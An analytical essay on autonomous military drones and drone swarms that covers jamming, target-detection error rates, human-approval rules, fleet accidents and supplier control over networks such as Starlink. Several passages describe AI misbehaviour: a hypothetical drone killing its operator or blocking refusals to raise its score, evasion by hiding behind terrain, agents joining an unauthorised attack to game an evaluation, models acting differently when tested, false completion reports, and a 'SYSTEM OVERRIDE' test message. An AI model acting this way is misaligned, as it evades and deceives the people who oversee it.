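Software can fly a drone without deciding whether it attacks. *Multi-drone control* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026) describes cargo drones that fly in a group without satellite navigation, on routes that software calculates. An operator switches between them and takes manual control only in the final minutes. The battalion that uses them doubled its deliveries within a month, although the ministry does not say how many it made before. The ministry calls the drones invulnerable to electronic warfare, which can hardly be right, because the operator needs a working link to the drone to take control at the end.

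### Why designers remove the need for a link

Jamming is most likely to break the command link on the final approach, when a drone's pilot needs it most. Designers can strengthen the link or have on-board software complete the attack without it. The software makes jamming the link useless as a defence, but jamming can still block a recall order, which travels over the same link. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, considers jammed environments the strongest military argument for autonomy, but points out that the human fail-safe disappears in them.

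When jamming leads designers to move target selection on board a drone, they can still keep a recall channel that works in all but the heaviest jamming. A recall order takes only a few bytes, so it is much easier to protect than the live video a pilot needs. The drone can also listen for the order without transmitting, so having a receiver need not reveal the drone's position. If a drone has no recall channel, somebody decided that it wasn't worth the weight, the cost or the risk that an enemy might forge the order.

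The shortage of operators also pushes armies towards autonomy. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine* reports that one Ukrainian brigade lost up to 70% of its drone operators in one week and that front-line units have 50–60% of their authorised strength. Even the smallest drone can need up to six people to control and maintain it, according to The Straits Times. In *Рои дронов*, an interview with the Ukrainian news channel 24 Канал, Serhii Kupriienko says he founded the software company Swarmer so that an army with many drones would not need a separate operator for each.

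The speed and volume of detections add to the pressure on human reviewers. Avengers, a Ukrainian system that searches drone and camera footage for enemy equipment, can identify up to 12,000 objects a week, or one every 50 seconds around the clock. People still validate these targets, but The Cipher Brief asks at what point their validation stops being a real check.

Interceptors, which are drones that destroy other drones in the air, leave even less time. ALITA, a Ukrainian battery in development, is to have a crew of two and 64 interceptors that fly at up to 450 km/h. At top speed, an interceptor travels 625 m while its operator thinks for five seconds. *Украинские дроны получили режим "Терминатор"*, a Russian-language report by the Ukrainian outlet РБК-Украина, says that ALITA's operator will still give the final command and that the defence ministry bans the use of AI in the final stage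 of an interception. The ban is hard to reconcile with the Octopus, another Ukrainian interceptor, which was designed to destroy incoming drones without a person approving each attack. The rule may have an exception for air defence, or the designers may have gone further than the ministry currently allows.

### Swarmer: people choose the target, software runs the attack

Swarmer's software is the best-documented system that divides an attack among a group of drones. *Drone Swarms Go to War*, which draws on a 2025 Wall Street Journal report, describes a typical group of one scout and two bombers, with an operator, a planner and a navigator. The operator sets a zone to search, looks at the targets marked in the scout's video and orders the strike. The software then works out which bomber acts and when, based on each one's distance to the target, battery charge and remaining bombs.

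Cherevko (2025) writes in *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* that the drones coordinate attacks without direct operator control. This describes the bombing but omits that an operator orders it to begin.

The bombers keep attacking until the software recognises the target as destroyed. Deciding when to stop matters more than choosing which drone goes first, because a person watching a trench might notice soldiers trying to surrender. A program that checks only for destruction would continue the attack.

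The operator can abort the mission. But to give the enemy less to jam, the operator may transmit to the group only once a minute, so an abort order could be delayed by up to 60 seconds. A bomber flying at 15 m/s covers 900 m in that time, and the attack may be over before the order arrives.

Claims about how widely drone swarms are used vary. A Ukrainian officer said his unit had used the software more than a hundred times, usually with three drones, and that others had used up to eight, according to Straight Arrow News' *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces*. Swarmer claims more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024 but does not say how many involved several drones working together. In May 2026 the head of the defence ministry's AI centre said swarms were still in the test phase, according to blue News' *Ukraine relies on AI-controlled swarms of drones*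 (2026).

These statements can both be true if the officials meant hundreds of drones and the company was counting every flight. Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) accepts that Swarmer's system moves some decisions from the operator to the network, but sees no sign that either side can yet do this on a large scale. It classes Russia's attacks with hundreds of Shahed drones as salvos rather than swarms, because each drone generally follows its own assigned route.

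Swarmer's other chief executive, Alex Fink, told reporters that the technology could not yet be trusted to make even tactical decisions about whether a target matters. "People should remain in control," he said.

### The "Terminator" trial

New Scientist reported on 10 June 2026 that fully autonomous drones had killed soldiers, and the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) confirms the date of the report. The claim came from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, head of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center. He made it at a press event organised by the Ukrainian embassy, according to the Ukrainian news report *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні* (Главком).

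In an interview quoted in 24 Канал's *Автономний український дрон таємно знищував російських солдатів*, Kokhanovskyy said the trial took place about two years earlier near the towns of Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. Ten quadcopters flew 3 to 5 km to the front in about ten minutes, then switched to a mode called "Terminator", in which software searched a set area and attacked whatever it found. There was no link and no video, he said. Crews later inspected the area with piloted drones and found, in his words, "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

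Kokhanovskyy's role in the trial is unclear. 24 Канал quotes him as saying "we simply launched them", but РБК-Украина reports that Aero Center, which the press has linked to the trial, had no connection with it.

The check after the attack was weak because artillery or other drones could have killed the soldiers and wrecked the truck, and no account mentions a survey of the area just before the attack. Even if some of the ten quadcopters did hit two soldiers and a truck, nobody has said what the others hit or published any footage. UNIAN, a Ukrainian news agency, notes that it is unclear how well the quadcopters performed compared with piloted drones.

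OECD's *Autonomous AI Drones Cause Fatalities in Ukraine Combat Test* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, nevertheless calls this the first confirmed case of AI systems killing people in combat. The entry's summary is labelled "AI generated". Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) says Kyiv has not confirmed the trial and is unlikely to.

Major Danylo Polozhukhno of the 3rd Army Corps was the only commander to reply publicly. He said his unit's drones can lock on to a target, track it and steer themselves over the last few metres, but the unit does not use drones that select and attack targets without an operator. He took no part in the trial, so his answer neither supports nor contradicts Kokhanovskyy's.

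Kokhanovskyy has a commercial interest in the subject because Aero Center is developing ALITA. When journalists asked whether he hoped to run such systems without human approval, he said he would very much like to. He also said officials were discussing a looser rule with defence companies. His story is plausible, because the necessary parts all existed in 2024, but it rests on his account alone.

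Even if this is true, it may not be the first case. A 2021 UN report suggested that a Turkish Kargu-2 drone might have attacked autonomously in Libya, though nobody confirmed any deaths. In an April 2026 report cited by blue News, the military analyst Kateryna Bondar concludes that Russia has "probably" used a fully autonomous system in combat.

Tom's Hardware mentions an academic who inferred that the trial must have shown the military value of keeping people in the loop, because nobody repeated it. The ministry's ban would explain just as well why nobody did.

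### How an accurate detector hits the wrong objects

Suppose, with invented figures, that an area contains 10 real targets and 1,000 other objects, such as tractors, sheds and civilian cars. The software detects 95% of real targets and mistakes 1% of the other objects for targets. It will find 9.5 real targets on average and raise 10 false alarms. If the drones attack everything the software reports:

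**share of attacks on the wrong object = 10 ÷ (10 + 9.5) ≈ 51%**

Suppose drones search an area containing 1,000 civilian objects and 10 real targets. Software that is 99% accurate on civilian objects would mistakenly attack about 10 of them. If it also attacked every real target, about half its attacks would be mistakes. That share would be about 10% with 100 real targets in the same area, and 91% with only one. A commander therefore cannot judge the danger from the software's test scores without an estimate of what is in the area, which can change during the search.

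Designers can make the software stricter by raising its threshold. If this cut false alarms to 0.1% and detection to 70%, the drones would make one mistaken attack for every seven correct ones, but three of the ten real targets would escape, which an army under attack may not accept.

A person can also check each report. If the operator rejects eight of the ten false alarms and an average of 0.5 real targets, about 18% of attacks are mistakes, compared with 51% if the operator approves every report.

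False-alarm rates in the field also depend on location. Project Maven, the Pentagon's image-recognition programme, was first trained on images from the Middle East and Afghanistan. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, it was little use over Ukraine when Russia invaded, until staff added satellite images of the country.

Some mistaken attacks would not count as false alarms. If the target description is "any person in this area", as it may have been in the Terminator trial, a farmer is a correct detection. Civilians' safety then depends entirely on whether the person who chose the area was right that it contained no civilians, and whether any have entered it since.

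### Should the law require a human decision?

Delegating to software has advantages. If a drone is jammed, software that tracks the target can still guide it to the object the pilot chose. Without that software, the drone might crash into a house. Software also does not tire during a six-hour watch, and it does not need to protect itself, so designers can make it wait when a frightened soldier would shoot. The Cipher Brief argues that in air defence, requiring a person to approve every interception during a mass attack may lead to more deaths than it prevents.

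Militaries can protect drone operators without letting software choose the targets. Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, wants to take operators off the battlefield, and his near-term plan is to let them fly drones from anywhere in the country. That requires longer communication links, but the operators can still choose the targets. The only reasons to let software choose them are the shortage of people and jamming.

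Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the US Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal attack. Commanders could waive the rule if they notified Congress, and defensive systems that have to react immediately would be exempt. The group argues that people need about three seconds to form even a minimal understanding of a situation, and that extra time helps little after about seven seconds.

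One of the two studies it cites for these limits tested drivers of automated cars in a laboratory. Those drivers look up at a familiar kind of scene, but a drone operator may have to judge a blurred figure in an unfamiliar valley. The proposal is also hard to reconcile with the group's own account of Patriot, the US air defence system. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a Patriot crew had less than ten seconds before it shot down a friendly Tornado jet, and the group says that at such speeds the difference between automatic and manual operation becomes meaningless. Yet the proposal's minimum is only five seconds. The operator with 40 drones and 15 seconds for each decision would have three times that minimum and could still approve every request without reading it.

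The Army's remedy after the Tornado shootdown did not work either. It kept the launchers on standby so that a person would have to take a deliberate step before they fired. An officer then ordered launchers to "ready", apparently only to prepare them, without realising that this was the last human decision before firing. The order automatically started an engagement that destroyed another friendly aircraft.

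A minimum time to stop an attack would still rule out drones that have no link, because nobody could use the five seconds to stop them. The rule would be strong if commanders could not waive it. They would probably ask for waivers mainly where jamming is heavy, which is where drones are hardest to recall.

A better rule for attacks on ground targets would require that a person has looked at the particular target. A poor link is enough for this. A compressed still picture of 20 kilobytes takes 16 seconds to send at 10 kbit/s, a rate far too low for piloting, and a bunker or a parked truck will usually still be there when the answer comes back. The rule would prevent some attacks on moving vehicles, and nearly all of them under the heaviest jamming. That loss seems acceptable, given how quickly false alarms outnumber real targets on the ground.

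For interceptors, by contrast, a person's approval can add little except delay. Over a city at night, with civilian flights grounded, most objects of the right size and speed are attacking drones and none has people on board, so few false alarms are possible.

### Are limits set in advance a form of control?

A government that sends drones to find and attack armoured vehicles in one valley for half an hour has given them a fairly exact order. People who defend delegating attack decisions to software can reasonably call this control.

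But if the drones have no link, the government loses control of them until the half hour is over, because it cannot see what they are doing or stop them when the facts change. Limits on time and area keep this loss small. Fewer surprises are likely in ten minutes over one square kilometre than in six hours over a whole district. If the drones can still receive a recall, as Swarmer's groups can about once a minute, the government has delegated the attack but kept most of its control.

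Limits must also work when the drone loses its link, and some are more reliable than others. A time limit needs only an on-board clock, which jamming does not affect. A limit on target types depends on how accurately the software recognizes targets. A limit on area fails if jamming or spoofing causes an error in the drone's estimated position, which may be how drones hit the oil tanks at Rēzekne in Latvia.

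The government may not find out afterwards what a drone did, either. A drone that explodes on its target destroys any record it carried, and without a link there are no operator logs or video. According to Small Wars Journal, this will likely make unlawful attacks harder to verify and easier to deny. After the Terminator trial, the only way to learn what the drones had done was to send piloted drones to look.

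## Can fleet software do what nobody ordered?

A commander who sends drones to attack armoured vehicles in a valley has chosen to let software find the vehicles, but software can also do things that nobody chose. Of these, a machine turning on its operators has the least evidence behind it, although it is the possibility that headlines usually feature.

| What goes wrong | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
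| An ordinary fault, such as a programming error or a mistaken command | Accidents with real drones |
| Poor performance in unfamiliar conditions | Many experiments in machine learning, and some field experience |
| Unplanned interaction among drones that each work properly | Mostly simulations, with a few physical tests |
| Software that resists its operators | No known case in a drone fleet |

### The US Navy's boat accidents

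On 23 June 2025, a support boat was towing a drone boat out of Channel Islands Harbor in California for a Navy test. The drone boat suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water. He was unhurt. DefenseScoop reported that the Navy stopped the test early and called the Coast Guard for help.

The drone boat should not have been able to move by itself. Its engines were in neutral and its autonomy mode was off, according to Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, as quoted in Isegoria's blog post *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026). Somebody then sent "an inadvertent command that turned the engine on", according to The Maritime Executive. So a person did give the order, by mistake, and the boat accepted it while tied to another vessel. Engineers can prevent this with an interlock, which blocks a command when the machine is in the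 wrong state for it, like the one that lets a car start only in "park".

The second accident happened in July, during a test meant to show off the Pentagon's best drone boats. One boat stalled, and while officials tried to fix a software fault, another boat ran into its side, flew over its deck and landed in the water. Rival companies BlackSea and Saronic had each built one of the boats.

Reuters revealed this collision in a report carried by TRT World. An unnamed person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents came from a mix of software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. The Navy and both manufacturers declined to comment. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, then indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris,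 which supplied autonomy software for some of the vessels. L3Harris said it stood behind the safety of its product. No official finding is public, and the pause does not establish fault.

If the anonymous account is right, the problem lay in how two companies' programs worked together. One program may treat silence as "carry on" and the other as "stop", and each can still pass its own tests. In both accidents, people could not stop a boat during the few seconds that mattered, though neither accident suggests that software was pursuing an aim of its own. BlackSea has delivered more than 100 boats of this type, so a fault in the design could affect all of them.

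### Unfamiliar conditions

Image-recognition software learns from examples, and it makes more mistakes on pictures that differ from them. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, following the original method as closely as they could. Existing programs scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new pictures, although nobody had tried to make them harder. Smoke, snow and camouflage change what a drone's camera sees far more than the new test set changed the photographs.

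The software may give no warning when an object is unlike anything in its training. It assigns whichever label fits best, sometimes with high confidence. *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that in July 2026 a Russian drone heading for propane tanks in Zaporizhzhia hit a wall and killed three civilians. Experts thought it was an experimental AI-guided model, but the collision alone does not show whether the software misread the scene.

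In a fleet, having a second drone check a target may do little to prevent errors. If two drones each mistake a tractor for a tank 1% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong once in 10,000 cases. If they run the same software and view the tractor from a similar angle, both will be wrong nearly once in 100.

### Drones that get in each other's way

A drone swarm can fail even when every drone follows its rules. *Decentralised Drone Swarm Formation under Silent Failures with ACO Pheromone Claims* (2026) describes simulated drones that divide up the places in a formation among themselves. In one set of 720 runs without a safety filter, every run ended in collisions. The same runs had no collisions with the filter, which blocks any planned move that would bring two drones too close together.

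Across all the experiments, drones overlapped in 5 of 21,088 runs with the main controller, never by more than 1% of a drone's diameter. Four of the five cases occurred in traffic jams in swarms of 150 or 300, where the drones were packed so tightly that no safe move existed and the filter selected the least bad one. The paper leaves open how to design a filter that is safe even in jams.

The number of pairs of drones that could conflict grows faster than the fleet. Ten drones form 45 pairs, and 300 form 44,850. If each pair had a one-in-100,000 chance of a conflict on a flight, the group of ten would average one conflict about every 2,200 flights, and the group of 300 would average one about every two flights.

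Simulations probably understate the problem. *Flocking phase transition and threat responses in bio-inspired autonomous drone swarms* (2025) describes a persistent gap between theoretical models and real swarms, which face inaccurate sensors, delayed messages and disturbed air. Researchers also tend to study one difficulty at a time. Taylor and Nowzari warn in *The impact of catastrophic collisions and collision avoidance on a swarming behavior* (2019) that this can hide side effects that appear only when the difficulties combine.

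### How an operator's refusal becomes a cost

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's head of AI testing and operations, told a conference in London about a drone that had learned in simulation to destroy anti-aircraft missile sites. In his account, a human operator had the final say on each attack, but the drone "got its points by killing that threat", as Business2Community quotes him, so it killed the operator who kept refusing permission to attack. When further training penalised this, it destroyed the communications tower that carried the refusals.

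None of this happened, even in simulation. According to Demarest (2023), in *Air Force official's musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral*, an Air Force spokesperson said the service had conducted no such simulation and called the story a "hypothetical thought experiment". Aviacionline reported that Hamilton told the conference's host, the Royal Aeronautical Society, that he "misspoke". Daily Kos' *AI Drone Operator Frags Its Commanding Officer* reproduces the Society's correction, in which Hamilton also says the Air Force would not need to run the experiment to see that the outcome is plausible. However, an undated page on the Belarusian site ctv.by, still online in 2026, presents the story as a real test and adds that nobody was hurt.

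The reasoning behind the story is sound. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, receives points and adjusts itself to repeat whatever scored well. Suppose it gets 10 points for each missile site it destroys and nothing for anything else, and the operator approves seven attacks in ten. A program that obeys averages 7 points per site, while one that attacks regardless, or prevents the refusals from arriving, gets 10. The program doesn't need to be hostile to the operator to act this way, because obeying refusals lowers its score.

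A penalty of 50 points for harming the operator would prevent only one way of avoiding refusals. The program might still learn to fly the drone behind a hill whenever the operator's answer was due. That would be harder to detect than an attack on a communications tower, because it would look like an ordinary lost link.

Designers could instead award 10 points for obeying a refusal. Blocking the operator would then earn no extra points, but a refused target would score as much as a destroyed one, and the program might learn to propose absurd targets. Nate Soares and colleagues analysed this kind of problem in *Corrigibility* (2015) and found no scoring rule that met all their requirements. A safer design prevents the program from blocking a refusal, for instance by using a separate circuit that arms the weapon only on the operator's signal.

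Badly chosen scores produce strange behaviour in practice. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program on a boat-racing video game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The program never finished the race but circled in a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly while its boat caught fire, and scored about 20% more than human players.

To resist its operator in this way, a drone's software would need a score to raise, training in which interference raised that score, and some means of interfering. Most drones lack such a score. Their autopilots follow fixed rules, and their image-recognition software was trained to label pictures rather than to win battles. Chin and colleagues add that people can lose control without an AI system gaining it, because disruption is enough. The Navy's boats fit that description better than Hamilton's drone does.

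In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents (AI programs that carry out computer tasks on their own) joined an unauthorised attack on the company Hugging Face during a security evaluation. METR, which tests AI systems, concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation scored them. Capable software can therefore act together beyond its authority in pursuit of a score. *It's Time to Rein in Lethal AI Drones* (Gordon, 2026) connects AI agents with armed drones. However, the evidence does not apply directly to drones, because the agents were general-purpose models with access to computer networks, while most drones run narrow programs and depend on people for fuel and ammunition.

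### General-purpose models as swarm commanders

That difference would shrink if a general-purpose model stood between the commander and the fleet. The Pentagon is paying companies to develop something close to this. The Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) announced a contest on 13 January, with up to $100 million in prizes, for software that would turn a commander's voice, text or touch into instructions for a mixed fleet of drones.

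The Pentagon's $100 million drone swarm contest is a large step up from its earlier swarm trials. One of those used about a dozen boats in very simple manoeuvres and another followed a choreographed plan, according to Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* (2026). The contest has five phases and eliminates companies as it goes. It starts with software alone, and later phases cover "target-related awareness and sharing" and finally "launch to termination" (Pentagon, quoted in DroneDJ, 2026).

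Known entrants include SpaceX and xAI, which are working on the whole project, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*. OpenAI takes part through a partner and limits its contribution to functions such as voice control, excluding target selection and swarm operation. Google's proposal succeeded, but the company withdrew on 11 February after an internal ethics review, according to Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026). The contest was supposed to take six months. In November the Pentagon was still describing live tests and promising to provide results once the contest ended, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead*, so outsiders cannot yet judge how well the software works.

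Several defence officials told Bloomberg that generative AI should only translate orders, not control the drones. But translation can involve a lot of judgement. Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* (2026) quotes a sample order from the contest for vehicles to hold position and save their batteries "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". The order does not define a threat or specify what the vehicles should do when one crosses. A sergeant would ask, but the software may have to decide for itself, because the contest's guidance calls for it to keep working when jamming cuts it off from people.

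Designers can limit what a language model can order. *CommandSwarm* (Majeed and Majid, 2026) filters the spoken command for unsafe requests, then has a language model turn it into a tree of simple actions. An ordinary program checks the tree and rejects any action not on an approved list. This stops the model from inventing a manoeuvre that the drones cannot perform. The check cannot detect a valid plan that the commander did not mean, such as a search of the wrong valley, so a single misunderstanding can send the whole fleet there.

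Published results come mostly from simulation. In *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026), a swarm given one written instruction found its target incident in 95.7% of 255 simulated missions and failed in the other 11. Tests on physical drones and a study of how well users notice the system's errors are still to come. *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (2026) connects language models to a real autopilot and tests them on ten missions, some of which they can pass only by refusing. The missions include a flight to a point 50 km away at a height of 20 metres and a message that begins "SYSTEM OVERRIDE". The test uses flight data to measure success, which matters because a language model can wrongly report that it has completed a task.

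The same weakness could mislead a commander whose link is down. A model at the control station might report that the fleet is holding position, based on data from ten minutes ago. The contest's guidance addresses this by requiring a realistic display of the state of communications, "preventing false assumptions of control". Commanders would also benefit from seeing the plan on a map before the drones carry it out, because a model can repeat an order word for word and still produce the wrong plan. The order to stop should not pass through the model.

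### Escalation between two fleets

Two opposing fleets could follow their orders exactly and still start a battle that neither government wanted. If both have standing permission to return fire, one false detection could lead them to exchange fire. Paul Scharre called this a "flash war" in his book *Army of None* (2018), after the stock-market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010.

That afternoon, a fund used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, according to a joint report by two US market regulators. The program set its pace by trading volume and ignored the price. Fast trading programs bought the contracts and passed them back and forth, which raised the volume, so the first program sold faster. US share indices fell by 5–6% within minutes. An automatic five-second pause on the futures exchange stopped the cycle, and prices soon recovered. Exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades made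 at absurd prices. Two hostile drone fleets have no shared system that can pause them both, and the damage from their attacks can't be reversed.

The usual reply is that weapons move more slowly than trades and soon run out. How much this helps depends on what triggers a response. Imagine two fleets of 500 armed drones, 5 km apart. Each fleet answers every salvo with one twice as large, two seconds after the trigger. The drones fly at 50 m/s, so they take 100 seconds to arrive. If the fleets respond to impacts, the tenth salvo comes after about 15 minutes, and commanders have some time to step in. If they respond to launches, it comes after 18 seconds. By then one fleet has launched all its drones, so running out of weapons ends the exchange only after the drones that will do most of the damage are in the air. Each government still has up to 100 seconds to recall its drones before they arrive,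 if they can receive the order.

War games give mixed evidence on whether drones make escalation more likely. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), from the research institute RAND, describes a game in which the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. Erik Lin-Greenberg's *Wargame of Drones* (2022) found that players retaliated less when an opponent shot down a drone than when it shot down a crewed aircraft. A real case from 2019 supports this finding. After Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone, President Donald Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that the likely deaths would be out of proportion to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft.

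These findings are compatible, because leaders can show restraint over a lost drone only if they make the decision. A government can preserve the chance for restraint by letting its fleet shoot down incoming drones automatically but requiring a person's order for any attack on the ships or bases that launched them. This does not slow the defence, and it prevents a false alarm from automatically growing into a battle. No exchange of the kind Scharre describes is publicly known, so the evidence for this risk comes from reasoning and games.

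### What testing can and cannot establish

Testing can prove that a fault exists, but it can only put an upper limit on how often faults occur, and that limit applies only to the software version and conditions tested. Suppose engineers update the software every two weeks, and the fleet makes 1,000 test flights between updates. Even if no serious faults occur on those flights, testers can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3 in 1,000 flights. A fleet of 1,000 drones could therefore still average up to about three serious faults each time it took off.

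Trials with the US Army show how quickly test results can go out of date. In November 2026 soldiers in Hawaii tested uncrewed ground vehicles from six companies for carrying supplies and evacuating the wounded. Some vehicles lacked mobility or were top-heavy, according to MeriTalk's *Army Plans Up to 6 Autonomous Resupply Agreements*, although an officer said that a vehicle that struggles in the jungle might still do well in Europe. The companies then had about 45 days to improve their systems before the next assessment. Those improvements are the purpose of the trial, but the Army will then assess machines that differ from the ones its soldiers tested.

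Engineers can rerun every old scenario in simulation after each update, which takes few resources and catches known faults that have returned. These tests are less conclusive when the software uses a language model. *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm* (2026) notes that identical inputs may produce different behaviour in a swarm. If a model misreads an order once in 200 attempts, testers must repeat that order about 600 times for a 95% chance of seeing the mistake. Some models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Chin and colleagues note that Meta's safety policy lists "evaluation awareness" among the abilities that could contribute to a loss of control.

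A fleet's designers can make testing more useful by keeping the stop order, the weapon lock and the collision filter in a small separate program that they rarely change. Evidence about that program then builds up over the years while the rest of the software changes. But how well the program works still depends partly on the other software. In the formation simulations, some other methods of assigning places made more drones wait in the same spot, and the collision filter then allowed more and deeper overlaps. An update that leaves the filter unchanged can still expose it to new conditions, so engineers need to repeat the most crowded tests whenever they change how the drones plan.

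## Who besides the government could command or disable its fleet?

The company that writes a fleet's software updates could break its collision filter by accident or change the fleet's behavior on purpose. Whoever runs the fleet's network or AI model has similar power, so a government that buys a fleet shares control of it with its suppliers. A group of officers or officials could also try to take control of the fleet for themselves.

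| Supplier | What it can do | What contracts usually provide | Time to replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network owner | Cut off or slow terminals, singly or across a region | Commercial terms exclude weapons, and military contracts are mostly secret | Years for a satellite network, weeks for partial substitutes |
| Vehicle maker | Change flight limits by update, or withhold updates and spare parts | The maker keeps the source code and licenses its use | Months for small drones, years for large ones |
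| AI developer | Train a model to refuse tasks, filter requests or end access | A usage policy lists forbidden uses | Roughly six months for a language model |

The replacement times are rough estimates, and a fleet built around one supplier could take longer.

### The network owner

The owner of a satellite network needs to know where a terminal is to serve it, and which account it belongs to for billing. The owner can therefore set rules by location, account or speed, and terminals in Ukraine have been subject to all three.

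The dispute over where Starlink would work began in September 2022, when Ukraine wanted to use drone boats that relied on it to attack the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea. Elon Musk has said that he refused a request to activate the service there because doing so could have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk suggested that he had switched off existing coverage, but Isaacson later corrected this and said that coverage in the area had never been on, according to National Herald's *Elon Musk accuses Ukraine of breaching Starlink rules as dispute deepens*. Musk has also said that US sanctions barred SpaceX from serving Crimea without US government approval.

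The correction matters because declining to extend a service is easier to defend than withdrawing it during an attack. Either way, a foreign businessman could veto an attack that Ukraine's government had decided on.

A more serious allegation concerns a Ukrainian counteroffensive in the same year. In July 2025 Reuters cited three people familiar with the matter who said Musk had ordered Starlink coverage disabled in parts of Ukraine during the counteroffensive. SpaceX disputed the report without specifying what was wrong with it, according to National Herald. In February 2023 SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said openly that the company had taken steps to prevent Ukraine from using Starlink for some offensive purposes, including drone attacks.

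Controlling Starlink access by account helped Ukraine. Russian forces had begun mounting Starlink terminals on attack drones, although US sanctions forbid sales to Russia. The terminals let operators steer the drones in real time at low altitude, and Ukraine's jammers had little effect. Fedorov, then defence minister, said the only technical solution was a "whitelist" of approved terminals, according to UNN's *Ukraine launches Starlink "whitelist" in response to Russian use of terminals*. Civilians registered their terminals at public service centres, and soldiers used a secure military system. SpaceX then blocked terminals not on the list.

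The cut-off took effect on about 5 February 2026. Russia's defence ministry did not comment, but Russian military bloggers complained about it, and one wrote that there were no alternatives (Kent, Vlasova and colleagues, 2026, *Ukrainian Defense Ministry says Starlink terminals used by Russia in Ukraine*). Three Ukrainian commanders said they had intercepted Russian messages about terminals failing in large numbers (Kyiv Independent, *Starlink ‘catastrophe’ for Russia as Musk shuts down access across front line*). The cut-off itself is well established, since people on both sides described it.

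Its military effect is less certain. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to the defence minister, called the measure a catastrophe for the Russians. Other Ukrainian officers told the Kyiv Independent that Russian assaults had merely slowed, or that they had noticed no change. One drone operator expected the measure to "only buy us a few weeks". The list also disconnected some Ukrainian units. Tetiana Chornovol, a combat officer, said that two of her positions lost communication until her unit brought in another system.

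### The speed limit on Starshield

Eight months later, SpaceX's ability to set rules for terminals worked against Ukraine. An analyst quoted in The Insider's *SpaceX limits StarShield speeds on Starlink terminals used by Ukrainian drones* said that commercial Starlink stopped working in 2025 on drones flying faster than 160 km/h, while Starshield, the military service, kept working at higher speeds until 13 October 2026. The October limit therefore removed Starshield's main advantage for fast drones.

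Ukrainian officials said the restriction complicated strikes in occupied territory and slowed the interceptors used against Russian Shahed drones. A Shahed cruises at about 185 km/h, so an interceptor that has to stay below 160 km/h cannot catch one from behind.

Ukrainian forces learned of the limit only when they contacted SpaceX's customer support about the lost connections, according to Financial Express' *Elon Musk defends Starlink restrictions in Ukraine*. The ministry announced on 15 October that the system was working again, but this was true only for slow vehicles. On 24 October Yevhenii Khmara, by then the defence minister, confirmed that connections were stable above 400 km/h, according to Yeni Şafak's *Musk defends Starlink curbs, says offensive drone use never permitted*.

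Accounts conflict over who ordered the limit. Two US officials and a Western official told Reuters that Pentagon leaders had received a message that Ukraine's service needed to be slowed, and that the order came from inside the White House. Military Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026) reports their account and a senior US official's reply that the president never made such a request. That reply does not rule out an order from someone else in the White House. According to press reports collected in Meduza's *Ukrainian military says SpaceX restricted Starlink terminals without warning* (2026), Washington was then pressing Ukraine to stop attacking Russian oil refineries and had threatened to withhold intelligence and weapons.

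CBS News' *Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say* cites other sources who said that Musk made the decision himself after several conversations with officials about what the president wanted. It also reports Hegseth's statement that the Pentagon had issued no directives and that Starlink could enforce its own terms of service. President Trump said of whoever had ordered the slowdown, "I don't know who it was, but I'd like to find out."

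Both versions could be partly true if an official passed on a wish and Musk acted on it without a formal order. That would be uncomfortable for Washington as well as Kyiv. Musk says the US government owns and controls Starshield, yet the US president could not say who had slowed it.

On 24 October Musk wrote that Ukraine had used commercial Starlink for offensive drone strikes and that SpaceX had closed that loophole. This explanation does not account for the limit on Starshield, which he describes as a separate system. He also misdescribed the rules when he said the commercial service was for "civilian or defensive use". Under the published terms quoted in *Elon Musk says Ukraine broke Starlink rules with drone strikes* (Silverman, 2026), the service is not intended for "offensive or defensive weaponry", so an interceptor protecting a city is also outside the terms.

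The terms for Starshield are harder to establish. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that a private commercial contract governs Ukraine's access to Starlink. A source cited by Financial Express said that Ukraine's service was contracted through the US government until 15 May 2027. If that is right, Ukraine depends on a contract between its supplier and another state, and may have no right to enforce it. The Pentagon's inspector general declined to investigate the Starlink disruptions and told lawmakers that they were a contractual matter, according to ABC News' *Pentagon inspector general declines to investigate Starlink disruptions in Ukraine* (2026).

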